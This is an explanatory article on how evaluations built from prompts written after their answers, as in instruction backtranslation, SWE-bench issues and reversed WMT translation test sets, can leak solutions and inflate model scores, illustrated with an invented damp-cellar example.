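# Validity problems in evaluations whose prompts are derived from existing answers

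## How a prompt is derived from a finished answer

In the evaluation of large language models (LLMs), a derived prompt is a request written after its answer exists. The answer is something a person made for their own reasons, such as a short story, a survey article or a fix to a program. Another person, or more often now a model, reads it and writes an instruction that it could have answered. Researchers then give that instruction to the model under test and compare the output with the original. Test items are easy to produce this way because finished writing is far more plentiful than recorded requests with good answers. Each item also comes with a human-made answer to use as a standard. The drawback is that the prompts don't come from people who needed an answer.

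A natural prompt, x, is a request whose author wants an answer and does not yet have it. In a derived item, the finished text comes first and is called the reference answer, y*. A prompt writer uses y* to write the derived prompt, x̂ (read "x-hat"), and the model answers x̂. Statisticians put a hat on a symbol to mark an estimate, and here x̂ estimates a request that may never have existed, since most blog posts, for example, are not replies to anyone.

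### An example: the damp cellar

In an invented example, a homeowner publishes a 300-word advice post about her damp cellar. In July she found beads of water on the brick and mould on her storage boxes, and a contractor quoted £4,000 to waterproof the walls. Before paying, she taped a square of kitchen foil to the wall for two days. Drops formed on the side facing the room, so the water was coming from the air, not through the brick. She had been opening the window on hot days, and the humid air was condensing on the cold masonry. She now keeps the window shut in hot weather, airs the cellar on cool nights and runs a second-hand dehumidifier at 55% humidity. She advises against sealing paint and ends with a joke about the plum jam that survived.

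A prompt writer with this post in hand could produce any of these:

| Derived prompt | Wording | What it takes from the post |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only | Write a 300-word advice post about a damp cellar. | Subject, genre, length |
| One-sentence summary | Write a 300-word advice post by a homeowner who found that her damp cellar came from summer air condensing on cold walls, and who dried it by keeping the window shut. | Subject, genre, length, narrator, the cause, the main remedy |
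| Detailed outline | Write a 300-word first-person advice post about a damp cellar. Open with mouldy boxes in July and a £4,000 quote for waterproofing. Describe taping foil to the wall for two days and finding drops on the room side. Explain that humid summer air was condensing on cold brick. Recommend a shut window on hot days, airing on cool nights and a dehumidifier at 55%. Warn against sealing paint. End with a joke about plum jam. | Nearly everything except the sentences: the opening, the foil test and its result, the cause, every remedy, the warning, the order of the points, the ending |

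By contrast, a person with a wet cellar might type (also invented): "cellar walls dripping since june, boxes going mouldy, been quoted 4 grand for waterproofing, is it worth it?" This x contains symptoms, a price and a decision, none of which appear in the topic prompt. It leaves out the cause, which is explicit in the summary prompt and is what the person wanted help with. So x and x̂ differ in which details they contain as well as how many.

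Prompts in published pipelines range from a bare topic to an outline. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems that search the literature and write research reports. For its prompts, a model received the full text of a published survey article and wrote a query to which that article would be the ideal answer, at three levels of detail. One single-sentence prompt asks for advances in radar data representation for autonomous driving and adds little beyond a cutoff date and some rules on format and sources. One "detail-rich" prompt, on text classification with graph neural networks, specifies two families of method to compare, five models to analyse and three datasets to cover. Among pipelines that make training data, *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (2024) has a model reconstruct the hidden instruction behind a document in roughly 20, 50, 100 or 200 words, covering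 topics, structure, style and length if possible. In *Suri* (2024), the model writes a main goal and about ten constraints, some of them on elements that occur only once in the text. A *Suri* prompt for the cellar post would look much like the outline and would include the plum jam.

### From back-translation to instruction backtranslation

The reversed order comes from machine translation. A translation system learns from pairs of sentences, one in each language. Human-translated pairs are limited, while text in a single language is close to unlimited. Researchers had already tried generating the missing translations by machine for older, phrase-based systems. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, applied this idea to neural networks. To improve an English-to-German system, they ran 3.6 million real German sentences through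 a German-to-English system and added the resulting pairs to the training data as though the German had been translated from the English.

Back-translation uses a machine to translate German sentences into English, then trains an English-to-German system on the resulting pairs. It raised scores on news text by 2.8 to 3.4 points of BLEU, a measure of how far a system's wording overlaps with a human translation. Pairing the German sentences with an empty placeholder instead raised scores by only 0.4 to 1 point, so most of the gain came from the artificial English.

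The back-translated English did not have to be good. Sennrich and colleagues expected the method to be robust to noise, because only the English input was artificial and the German output that the system learned to produce was written by humans. They tested this with three sets of back-translations of different quality. The best and worst German-to-English systems used to make them differed by 6 BLEU points, but the English-to-German systems trained on their output differed by only 0.6 to 0.7 points.

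Put instructions in place of the source language and answers in place of the target language, and the same procedure yields training data for an AI assistant. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, made that substitution at Meta and gave the technique its name. They assumed that somewhere in the mass of human writing on the web there are passages that would make excellent answers to some user's instruction, and that a model can guess the instruction. The procedure goes like this:

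1. Train a backward model. They took 3,200 human-written pairs of instruction and answer and fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's language model, on them in reverse, with the answer as input and the instruction as output. The result estimates p(x|y), the probability of an instruction x given an answer y.
2. Generate candidate pairs. They extracted 502,133 self-contained passages from web pages, and the backward model wrote an instruction for each. Every candidate is a pair (x̂, y*), with a machine-made request and a human text.
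3. Score the candidates. A forward model, which had learned from the same 3,200 pairs in the usual direction, rated each candidate on a five-point scale.
4. Keep the top. They set the bar at 4.5 out of 5 and fine-tuned a better forward model on the pairs that cleared it, together with the original 3,200.
5. Repeat once. The better model rated all the candidates again. This time 41,821 pairs cleared the bar, about one in twelve, and the final model learned from those.

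When Li and colleagues trained on unfiltered candidates, adding more did not improve the model. When they trained on the selected candidates, their model outperformed, on a public leaderboard, every other LLaMA-based model that had not learned from a stronger system's outputs.

In one published pair, the answer is a passage about engagement rings. It names the round old European cut as the favourite of the Art Deco era, then describes the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts. The backward model generated the instruction "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." The pair works well for training because it combines a plausible question with an informative human answer. The instruction would cause problems as a test question, however, because the passage does not rank the cuts and, according to the passage, the emerald cut was standardised only in the 1940s.

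### Training pairs and test items

That difference is general because of how training uses a pair. Fine-tuning lowers −log p(y*|x̂), which makes the human text more probable given the instruction. Li and colleagues computed this quantity over only the words of the answer, so their final model was not trained to write anything like x̂. A clumsy instruction, or one that contains half the answer, is just a slightly odd context for a good piece of text, and the training set contains tens of thousands of other pairs.

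In a test, x̂ is the question, so any fault in it directly affects the score for that item. Tests are also small, and *ReportBench*, for example, has 100 prompts. A larger test would reduce only the effect of random faults. If every prompt includes the main finding of its reference answer, the errors all have the same sign, and adding prompts makes the average score more precise without removing the error. Translation researchers learned this from their own test sets, some of which contained sentences translated in the reverse direction.

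Li and colleagues' check of their selection step shows how much error training can tolerate. One of them labelled 250 candidate pairs by hand as high or low quality. The labeller agreed with 52% of the second-round model's top-quality picks, compared with 88% of GPT-4's. Yet when they fine-tuned small models on 100 examples from each selection, the win rates against an older OpenAI model were 37.7% and 41.0%, with standard errors of about 3 points each, so the results are hard to distinguish statistically. A training set is evidently still useful when nearly half its pairs are poor, but a benchmark with that many poor pairs would be hard to accept.

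The scoring criteria were also not designed for building a test, and they don't suit one. The five-point scale rates whether the answer is a good example of how an AI assistant should respond. It doesn't rate whether anyone would have asked x̂, or how much of y* appears in it. It also gives lower scores to writing that sounds like a person. An answer from someone's personal experience can score as low as 1, and a helpful one that reads like a blog excerpt gets a 3, so the filter would have removed the cellar post. That is sensible for an assistant's training data, but in a comparison between human and model writing, the same filter would remove the human texts that least resemble a model's.

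More recent pipelines are even less suited to making tests. *HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes training data for the humanities and social sciences. Each instruction must give the source's genre and length, summarise its core content and key points, and describe its structure and narrative voice. A model then answers the instruction, and a checker discards the pair unless the answer agrees with the source in content. Adding this check raised the trained model's average across 16 benchmarks from 51.3 to 55.2, so it is useful for training. If it were applied to a test set, it would keep the prompts from which a model can reconstruct the reference answer. But it could not distinguish prompts that pass because the content is obvious to anyone who knows the subject from those that pass because the instruction already supplied it.

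*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) starts closer to real requests, with queries that users wrote. It turns them into about 18 million templates with blanks, matches the templates to documents, and fills the blanks mainly with excerpts from the matching document. This produces more than a billion prompt-answer pairs. The prompts are phrased like a natural x, but their details still come from y*, so they can contain things that the supposed author could not have known.

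### Three jobs for one text

An evaluation can use a reference answer in up to three ways. The prompt writer can derive x̂ from it. Judges can read it beside the model's output as a rival and prefer or reject it. It can also be the grading key, which lists the points, facts or citations that a good output should contain. Only the first use makes the prompt a derived one, since evaluations that start from natural prompts can also use a human answer as a rival or a key. Problems usually start when the answer used to derive the prompt is also used as a rival or a key.

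*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) derived its prompts from existing stories and then compared the model's stories with those originals. The study used ten stories of about 500 words, chosen from the winners of a flash-fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each one to a premise, then wrote a new story of the same length from the premise without seeing the original. Readers saw both versions, without being told where either came from, and chose the kitschier. There was no grading key because there is no correct amount of kitsch. In one original, a man named Tom sits on a park bench for hours with a bottle in his denim jacket, remembering how he screamed a child's name across a playground. The nineteen-word premise describes a parent's guilt and despair after a loss caused by the parent's negligence and substance abuse. In the new story, a man named Sam is in a dark room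 with whiskey and a stuffed lion. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, and a study built on *New Yorker* stories also compared human work with a model's.

*ReportBench* uses the same survey article to derive the prompt and to grade the response. The score counts how many of the model's citations appear in the survey's bibliography, but it does not compare the text of the response with the text of the survey.

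Each job requires different properties. A source only has to be a plausible response to some request. A fair rival must have been written in response to the same request the model received, which is impossible for y* because x̂ did not exist when y* was written. A key should contain what any good answer must contain and little else. The cellar post is a good source but a bad key for the topic prompt. A reply that recommends checking the gutters and the slope of the ground outside gives good advice about damp cellars, but it would score zero on a checklist made from the post's advice on foil, windows and dehumidifiers.

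### Construct and ecological validity

Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. An ability such as giving sound household advice is a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly the way one measures height (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). A test can therefore offer only indirect evidence about it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity.

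Ecological validity is how well a result holds in real use. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, treat it as a special case of external validity, which is how well a finding holds outside the study that produced it. Bean and colleagues count it among the factors that affect construct validity, and report that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

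Whether the cellar prompts are valid depends on the claim they are used to support. A model that turns the outline into a pleasant post shows that it can write up another person's notes. The outline prompt may be a sound test of that ability, since ghostwriters do receive notes like these. The post is not evidence that the model can help with a damp cellar, because the prompt contained the diagnosis. The topic prompt leaves the diagnosis to the model but gives no symptoms, and few people with water running down their walls would send it.

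## Answer content that passes into the prompt

The outline prompt for the cellar post gives the model the cause of the damp, which the homeowner had to find for herself. This is an example of answer leakage, in which content from the reference answer reaches the model through the prompt and helps it in a way that a real user's request would not.

A prompt can take a lot from its reference answer without leaking the solution. It can include specification information, which is whatever the asker could say before having an answer, such as the purpose, the constraints and the format. If the reference answer is a post about a damp cellar, the mouldy boxes and the £4,000 quote are specification information, because anyone with that cellar would mention them. The cause of the damp and the remedies are solution information, which only someone with the answer would know.

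Some details are hard to classify as specification or solution information. A careful homeowner might tape up the foil before asking anyone, and then ask what drops on the room side mean. In that case the foil test is specification information and its interpretation is solution information. Nobody can sort the details of a post without first deciding whose request the prompt represents and what that person wants. The cause of the damp is the answer if the prompt represents someone who wants to know why the cellar is wet, but it is part of the brief if the homeowner has finished her investigation and wants a ghostwriter.

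### Questions from people who knew the answer

Question-answering researchers noticed leakage early because they could compare questions written by people who knew the answers with questions from people looking for the answers. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, annotators read a Wikipedia paragraph and wrote questions that it answered. TriviaQA contains trivia questions from the web, written by people who knew the answers. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google Search.

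Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, converted these three datasets and two others to the same task. The system gets only the question and must find the answer in English Wikipedia, split into just over 13 million passages. They compared two ways of finding the right passage. BM25, a standard keyword formula, ranks passages higher when they contain more of the question's words, and gives rare words extra weight. The learned retriever is a neural network that turns the question and each passage into lists of 128 numbers and scores each pair by the inner product of their lists. Through training, it can match a question to a passage that shares few of its words. With both methods, the same kind of reader model then picked the answer from the top passages. The scores below are exact match on the test sets, the percentage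 of questions for which the system's answer was identical to a reference answer.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | BM25 | Learned retriever | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google Search queries | 26.5 | 33.3 | +6.8 |
| WebQuestions | Google's search suggestions | 17.7 | 36.4 | +18.7 |
| CuratedTrec | Real queries, such as those in search engine logs | 21.3 | 30.1 | +8.8 |
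| TriviaQA | Trivia writers who knew the answer | 47.1 | 45.0 | −2.1 |
| SQuAD | Annotators with the paragraph in view | 33.2 | 20.2 | −13.0 |

The learned retriever beat BM25 on the datasets whose askers did not know the answer and lost to it on the rest. Lee and colleagues attribute the reversal to word overlap. One SQuAD question names the Automobile Club of Southern California and asks which other AAA club "chose to simplify the divide". Only someone looking at the paragraph would put it that way, and very few passages in Wikipedia contain those words together. BM25 uses every word, while the learned retriever represents a passage with 128 numbers, which can't record them all. A typical search query, such as one asking what the "zip" in "zip code" stands for, has far fewer of these distinctive words.

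A side experiment supports this explanation. Lee and colleagues prepared the retriever by training it to find the passage a given sentence came from, usually after deleting the sentence from that passage. When they never deleted it, the retriever could succeed by matching words alone, and its score on Natural Questions fell by 6 points, to almost exactly BM25's level.

The 13-point gap on SQuAD exaggerates the effect. BM25 led by only 1.6 points on the development set, which has different questions. SQuAD's roughly 100,000 questions come from just 536 articles, and Lee and colleagues attribute the learned retriever's drop on the test set to this narrow base. A better summary is that the learned retriever's lead of 7 to 19 points on real queries disappeared on questions written by people who knew the answer. A team that tested only on SQuAD would have chosen the worse retriever for search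 engine users.

Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *TyDi QA*, collected questions in 11 languages without showing annotators the answers. Each annotator saw only the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question that the snippet did not answer and that they wanted answered. The question could be on a loosely related subject. For example, a snippet that begins "Apple is a fruit" might lead to a question about the disease Steve Jobs died of. The team then searched Wikipedia with the question, and annotators looked for an answer in the top article. In a check of 100 snippets and their questions, each question shared one or two words with its snippet, and no snippet answered its question.

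*TyDi QA* questions also share few words with the text around their answers. In English, a question has on average 0.38 words in common with the 200 characters around the answer, compared with 1.52 for XQuAD, a dataset of SQuAD questions and their translations. In Russian, the figures are 0.16 and 1.13. People who have not seen an answer also ask vaguer questions. Clark and colleagues give the example "What is sugar made from?", which could be about chemistry or plants.

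Word overlap explains only part of what makes these questions hard, though. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, studied why models that beat people on SQuAD still struggled with Natural Questions and TyDi QA. A SQuAD item comes with one paragraph, while a Natural Questions item comes with a page of 131 paragraphs on average, and about half of those pages have no usable answer. Telling a model which paragraph held the answer and what type of answer to give, including none, raised its short-answer score from 57.4 to 68.3, compared with 57.5 for a single human annotator. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the paragraph and deciding whether an answer existed.

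This finding doesn't weaken the retrieval comparison, because BM25 and the learned retriever searched the same 13 million passages. But it points to a second kind of leakage. When someone writes a question from a paragraph, the paragraph always contains the answer, so the model never has to decide whether it does. Asai and Choi count about 60% of TyDi QA's questions as unanswerable from the supplied article. A later version of SQuAD added unanswerable questions, but annotators also wrote those while looking at the paragraph. A model could tell them from answerable ones 94.1% of the time, compared with 82.5% on Natural Questions.

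### Bug reports that contain the fix

Programmers often report bugs in public before anyone has fixed them, so coding researchers have thousands of natural prompts. SWE-bench is a benchmark of 2,294 such reports, or issues, from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. An AI agent receives an issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch, which the benchmark runs tests on. The reference answer is the patch the developers accepted. Some issues contain the fix even though nobody derived them from the patch, because the person reporting a bug is often a programmer who has already tracked it down.

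Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, examined the 251 SWE-bench issues that SWE-Agent, a coding agent running on GPT-4, had resolved. For 82 of them, or 32.67%, they found the solution in the issue or in the comments below it. One issue about SymPy, an algebra library, included the exact code change. They found similar rates in two subsets of SWE-bench, with 18 of 54 resolved issues in SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks, and 37 of 112 in SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks that people had screened for quality.

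These counts probably include solutions that the agent never saw, because they combine fixes in the issue description with fixes in the comments. Aleithan and colleagues write that models receive the comments along with the issue. But *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes the input as the issue statement and the code, and Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, describe it the same way and list SWE-bench Verified as supplying no hints. The figure of 82 is therefore an upper limit on the solutions the agent could have seen. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) does not separate the description from the comments, and repeats the 32.67% as the share of cases in which the issue description had the complete solution.

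The counts also cover only the issues the agent solved, and a bug is easier to fix when the report explains how. A manual classification of all 300 issue descriptions in SWE-bench Lite, excluding comments, gives a lower rate. The exact patch appears in 13 issues (4.3%), and another 29 (9.7%) describe every step of the fix in words, for a total of 42 (14%). If the two audits had used the same criteria, SWE-Agent would have solved 18 of the 42 issues that contained a solution (43%) and 36 of the other 258 (14%). This comparison is rough because the criteria differed, and bugs that come with a known fix may be easier anyway. It does explain how the rate can be 14% among all issues and 33% among solved ones. For a stronger agent that solves most of the benchmark, the rate among solved issues must move towards the rate among all issues.

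Aleithan and colleagues also report that SWE-Agent's success rate falls from 12.47% to 3.97% once they discard suspicious cases. Leaked solutions account for less than half of the drop. Of the 195 successes they removed, 82 had a solution in the issue or comments, 78 were faulty patches that passed weak tests, and 35 had not passed every test, according to the logs. The lower rate also counts all 82 leaked cases as failures, although the agent might have solved some of them without the help.

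A fix that the reporter wrote is not strictly answer leakage, because it was part of a real user's request. The 14% is more useful as a baseline. If one in seven prompts in a derived coding set contained a full solution, the set would reveal solutions about as often as real bug reports do. Partial help is more common. Around half of the Lite descriptions identify the file that needs editing, though fewer than 10% give the exact lines.

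### Requests written after the code

Other coding benchmarks take their task descriptions from pull requests. Developers use a pull request to submit a finished change, so they already have the solution when they write its title and description. Shayanfar and colleagues compared two such benchmarks. FEA-Bench, which has 1,401 tasks, supplies function signatures (a function's name and inputs) and docstrings (short notes that explain what a function does). FeatBench, which has 156 tasks, uses a language model to rewrite the pull request as a problem statement without hints about the implementation.

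They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on these and three other benchmarks and measured the size of the patches that passed the tests. On FEA-Bench, the typical patch was close in size to the developers' own. On FeatBench, the patches were larger, with more files, lines and functions changed. One would expect this difference if signatures and docstrings steer a model towards the developers' design. However, the benchmarks also use different projects and different kinds of change, and nobody added or removed hints while keeping the rest of a task the same. The comparison also covers only the size of successful patches, so it cannot show how much the hints raise the success rate.

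Supplying signatures makes sense because tests call a function by its name, and an agent has no way to guess a name the developers chose after the issue appeared. About 10% of the SWE-bench Lite descriptions lack necessary information, and some of those tasks require a function name or the wording of an error message that the description doesn't mention. SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark, adds written requirements to its issues. Including a function name in the prompt makes the grading fair, since a correct program would fail the test without it. It also makes the prompt less like a real request, because the name comes from the solution and a user would neither know it nor care about it.

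### A score for copied text

Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, needed a measure of leakage because their method uses a prompt writer that can see the answer. Their goal was practical advice for users on what to put in a request for, say, medical advice or a Python function. The method, AGOPS, works like this:

1. Start with a query that lacks necessary details, and with its reference answer.
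2. Give both to a prompt writer, GPT-4.1-mini, along with a draft guideline on what a good prompt should include. It writes a fuller prompt.
3. Give only that prompt to a second model, the solver, and check its answer.
4. Revise the guideline in light of the results, and repeat.

The method relies on the assumption that a complete answer reflects what the user knew but left out. But the easiest way to raise the solver's score is to put the answer in the prompt. When Richter and colleagues left the revisions unrestricted on a set of coding tasks, the resulting guideline required the writer to describe loop bounds, starting values and whether a comparison was "<" or "<=".

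Their leakage score, λ, counts short sequences of characters. Let P be the set of all six-character sequences in the derived prompt, A the set in the reference answer and Q the set in the original query. Then

λ = |(P ∩ A) \ Q| / |A \ Q|

The score is the fraction of sequences in the answer, excluding those the user had already typed, that appear in the prompt. A prompt that adds nothing from the answer scores 0, and one that contains the whole answer scores 1.

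Suppose the cellar post consisted of one line, "summer air made the cellar damp", and the user had asked "why is the cellar damp". The answer has 31 characters, counting spaces, and so 26 six-character sequences, from "summer" to "r damp". The query already contains the last 11, starting at " the c", which leaves 15 in the denominator. The prompt "explain how summer air makes the cellar damp" contains the first eight of those 15, up to "air ma", but not the rest, because it has "makes" where the answer has "made". So λ = 8/15, or 0.53.

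Most derived evaluations have no original query, so Q is empty and λ reduces to |P ∩ A| / |A|, the share of the answer's sequences that the prompt contains. The table gives both versions of λ for three prompts.

| Derived prompt | Gives the cause? | λ with the query | λ without a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| explain why the cellar is damp | No | 0/15 = 0 | 7/26 = 0.27 |
| explain how summer air makes the cellar damp | Yes | 8/15 = 0.53 | 19/26 = 0.73 |
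| explain how humid july weather wets a cellar | Yes | 0/15 = 0 | 2/26 = 0.08 |

Without the query, the first prompt scores 0.27 just for naming the subject. The third prompt scores only 0.08, although it contains the diagnosis in other words, so the harmless first prompt gets the higher leakage score. With the query, both prompts score zero, which is still wrong for the third. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that λ misses paraphrase.

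They also acknowledge that the score misses a prompt that gives away only the answer's conclusion. This happens because the score's denominator grows with the length of the answer. A full 300-word post has roughly 1,700 characters, so a prompt that copied the line about summer air would score about 0.015. Even the detailed outline, at about 420 characters, could not score much above 0.25 if every word came from the post. Richter and colleagues rejected only prompts that scored above a threshold, set between 0.25 and 0.45 for each dataset, so the outline would almost certainly pass. They chose each threshold so that about 99% of prompts known to be well specified would fall below it. A benchmark made from stories or blog posts has no such prompts to calibrate against.

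To catch bare conclusions, they also rejected any prompt containing a listed phrase such as "the correct answer is". On a set of medical questions, λ alone rejected 6.7% of the prompts that the writer produced before any optimisation, and adding the phrase list raised this to 18.0%.

### Missing details and leaked solutions

The AGOPS results show how much accuracy depends on the details in a prompt. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on four sets of questions. The shortened queries leave out information that the originals contain. The prompt writer could see the reference answer for the two middle columns.

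| Task | Shortened query | Writer, no guideline | Writer with AGOPS guideline | Full original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 24.8 | 54.6 | 89.1 | 94.1 |
| School word problems | 1.1 | 8.9 | 90.6 | 96.4 |
| Medical questions | 87.7 | 74.9 | 90.4 | 98.6 |
| Short Python programs | 33.9 | 49.7 | 87.6 | 77.0 |

The largest drop, 95.3 percentage points on word problems, is weak evidence about real users because the shortened query kept only the final question, as if someone had asked how many apples were left without saying how many there were. The medical queries, which lacked details about the patient, are closer to what a person might write, and the drop there was 10.9 points.

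The reference answers to the word problems are worked solutions, so they also mix specification and solution information. If one contains the line 12 − 5 = 7 (an invented example), the asker would have supplied 12 and 5, and 7 is the result. A prompt writer has to include 12 and 5 and leave out 7.

On the Python tasks, the AGOPS prompts beat the full originals by 10.6 points. Richter and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the originals. For example, one task is to write a function that checks whether a string represents an integer. The reference program returns None for an empty string, where most programmers would return False, and a test checks for None. GPT-4.1-mini failed this task on every attempt. A prompt that mentions the quirk tells the model what the function must do, but the quirk is probably an accident of how somebody wrote the reference program, and no user would have asked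 for it.

Gaps in the originals are unlikely to be the whole explanation. With the leakage check in force, AGOPS still produced a guideline for these tasks that includes an instruction to describe "the exact algorithm/logic embodied by the reference answer", including its loops and early returns. Such a description contains solution information, but it can get past λ because an English description of a loop shares few character sequences with the code. Richter and colleagues ran a second check, in which a model tried to reconstruct the reference answer from the prompt. Their prompts revealed more than the full originals did for the Python tasks, but not for the mathematics and medical questions.

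### Would a good user have said it anyway?

Detailed prompts are justified when the detail is specification information, because good users include it in their requests. The AGOPS results support this. The homeowner who wrote the cellar post could see her walls and boxes, so a prompt that omits the symptoms gives the model less information than she had. Cutting every derived prompt down to a bare topic would bias the comparison against the model.

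The argument that a thorough user might have included the same information is much weaker when the prompt contains part of the solution. Someone with a cellar problem can list every symptom and still not know the cause, and if they knew it, they would have less reason to ask. Programmers who report bugs are probably the users most likely to know the solution, since they can read the code, yet 86% of the SWE-bench Lite descriptions lack a complete solution.

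When users offer a solution, it is sometimes wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, 42 issue descriptions contain a complete fix, and another 15 propose a fix or steps that differ from what the developers did and could mislead an agent. An agent working from real issues has to judge whether to trust the reporter. A prompt writer working faithfully from y* passes on only the solution the author settled on, so the model can accept everything in the prompt. Even if a derived prompt contains as much solution information as a real request, that information is more reliable.

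For some uses, detailed hints are realistic. Shayanfar and colleagues advise teams to compare the hints in a benchmark with what their own engineers provide. Signatures belong in the prompt if the engineers normally design the interface before handing over a task. If they only describe what users need, a benchmark with signatures does not test the design work.

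## What translation research found about test items made in reverse

In question answering and coding, natural and derived prompts usually come from different datasets, so a comparison between them also compares different topics and answers. Machine translation allows a more direct comparison because, for years, its main public test sets contained both natural and derived inputs, and the same people rated the output for both.

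The test sets come from an annual competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Human translations are expensive, so the organisers used each one twice. For the 2017 contest in Chinese and English, translators put about 1,000 sentences from Chinese news articles into English and about 1,000 from English news articles into Chinese. The organisers then used all 2,001 sentence pairs to test translation in both directions.

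A Chinese-to-English system therefore received two kinds of Chinese sentences. Half were natural inputs, which a Chinese journalist had written and a translator had later put into English. For the other half, the reversed items, a journalist wrote an English sentence, y*, a translator turned it into a Chinese sentence, x̂, and the system had to turn x̂ back into English. Real users seldom need this last step, because anyone who wants the English can read the original.

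### Why translated text is easier to translate

Translationese is the set of features that distinguish translated text from text originally written in the same language. In *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, Zhang and Toral (2019) describe translations as simpler, more standardised and more explicit than original writing, with traces of the language they were translated from. A translator may use one common word where the author used several synonyms, or spell out something the author only implied. A machine translating the result then has fewer rare words to handle and fewer ambiguities to resolve. If the text is Chinese translated from English, its traces of English presumably also make it closer to the English that the system has to write.

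Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, checked the simplicity of the WMT 2017 sentences with the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. In samples of equal length, the ratio was 13% higher for original Chinese than for translated Chinese. Some of that gap may come from article length, because a long article tends to repeat its vocabulary. The English articles that Toral and colleagues later used in an experiment averaged 25.5 sentences, and the Chinese ones averaged 7.3.

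Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, removed this problem by keeping the content constant. They used human translations of original sentences as references, then had professional translators translate these references back into the original language. This gave them two versions of every input, the original and one derived from the reference. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with the reference, for systems trained only on human translations.

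| Direction | Original input | Input derived from the reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 33.7 | 39.7 | +6.0 |
| German to English | 40.3 | 46.9 | +6.6 |
| English to Russian | 31.3 | 42.8 | +11.5 |
| Russian to English | 43.8 | 49.9 | +6.1 |

Part of this gain could be answer leakage, because an input made from the reference may preserve its word order and choice of terms, which would help a system reproduce them. But professional translators who compared the output with the input, not the reference, also rated translations of the derived inputs higher in all four directions. So the derived inputs were easier to translate well.

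### The human-parity claim

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators on the WMT 2017 test set. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's quality scores for a machine's translations and their scores for human translations of the same sentences.

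The researchers commissioned new English translations of all the Chinese sentences as a human baseline, including sentences that had originally been translated from English. Bilingual crowd workers then saw a Chinese sentence with one translation and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately it conveyed the meaning. The best system, Combo-6, averaged 69.0 and the new human translations averaged 68.5, not a significant difference. Evaluations on three other samples from the test set were also ties, but those samples had the same mixture of original and translated Chinese.

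The translators had worked from the same Chinese text as the machine. Their work was a same-prompt human baseline, meaning new human answers to the derived prompt under the same conditions as the model's. The comparison still favored the machine, because a professional who already copes with difficult Chinese has less to gain from simple Chinese.

Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, separated the published ratings by the original language of the sentence:

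| Translation | Original Chinese (92 sentences) | Translated Chinese (89 sentences) | All 181 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human translation | 67.1 | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| Combo-6 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| Human lead | +2.8 | −3.8 | −0.5 |

The human translations and Combo-6 tied overall because the human translations led on original Chinese and Combo-6 led on translated Chinese. The human translations scored 2.9 points higher on translated Chinese than on original Chinese, while Combo-6 scored 9.5 points higher.

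Toral and colleagues collected new judgements from two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers, who read 49 articles in order. For each sentence, the evaluators could see the Chinese sentences before and after it, and ranked the human translation, Microsoft's and Google Translate's. Toral and colleagues converted the resulting 6,675 pairwise judgements into scores with TrueSkill, a method for rating competitors from their match results. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.939 and Microsoft's 1.199, a significant difference. On text translated into Chinese, Microsoft's scored 1.059 and the human translation 0.772, but the difference was not significant.

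Reversed items only partly explain the 2018 tie. Across all the articles together, Toral and colleagues' evaluators still ranked the human translation significantly higher, so the choice of evaluators and the surrounding sentences probably mattered too. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of context in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*. Their result on original language reuses Toral and colleagues' judgements, so it isn't independent confirmation, but they also ran a new experiment showing that evaluations using only original Chinese can still produce a tie if the judges see too little context. When professional translators judged the accuracy of isolated sentences, they preferred the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%, which was not a significant difference. When they judged whole articles, they preferred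 the human significantly more often, by 52.0% to 37.0%. Judges who see a sentence on its own can miss mistakes such as giving the same festival two different names.

### Inflated scores and changed rankings

Zhang and Toral looked for the same effect in 17 translation directions at WMT from 2016 to 2018. They recalculated the average human rating of the best system in each contest separately for original and reversed inputs. Reversed inputs received higher ratings in all 17 directions. The gap was largest for English to Turkish in 2017, where the winner averaged 53.4 overall, 40.0 on original English and 65.2 on translated English. It was smallest for Russian to English in 2018, at 0.1 points. The effect was generally weaker in directions where systems translated well.

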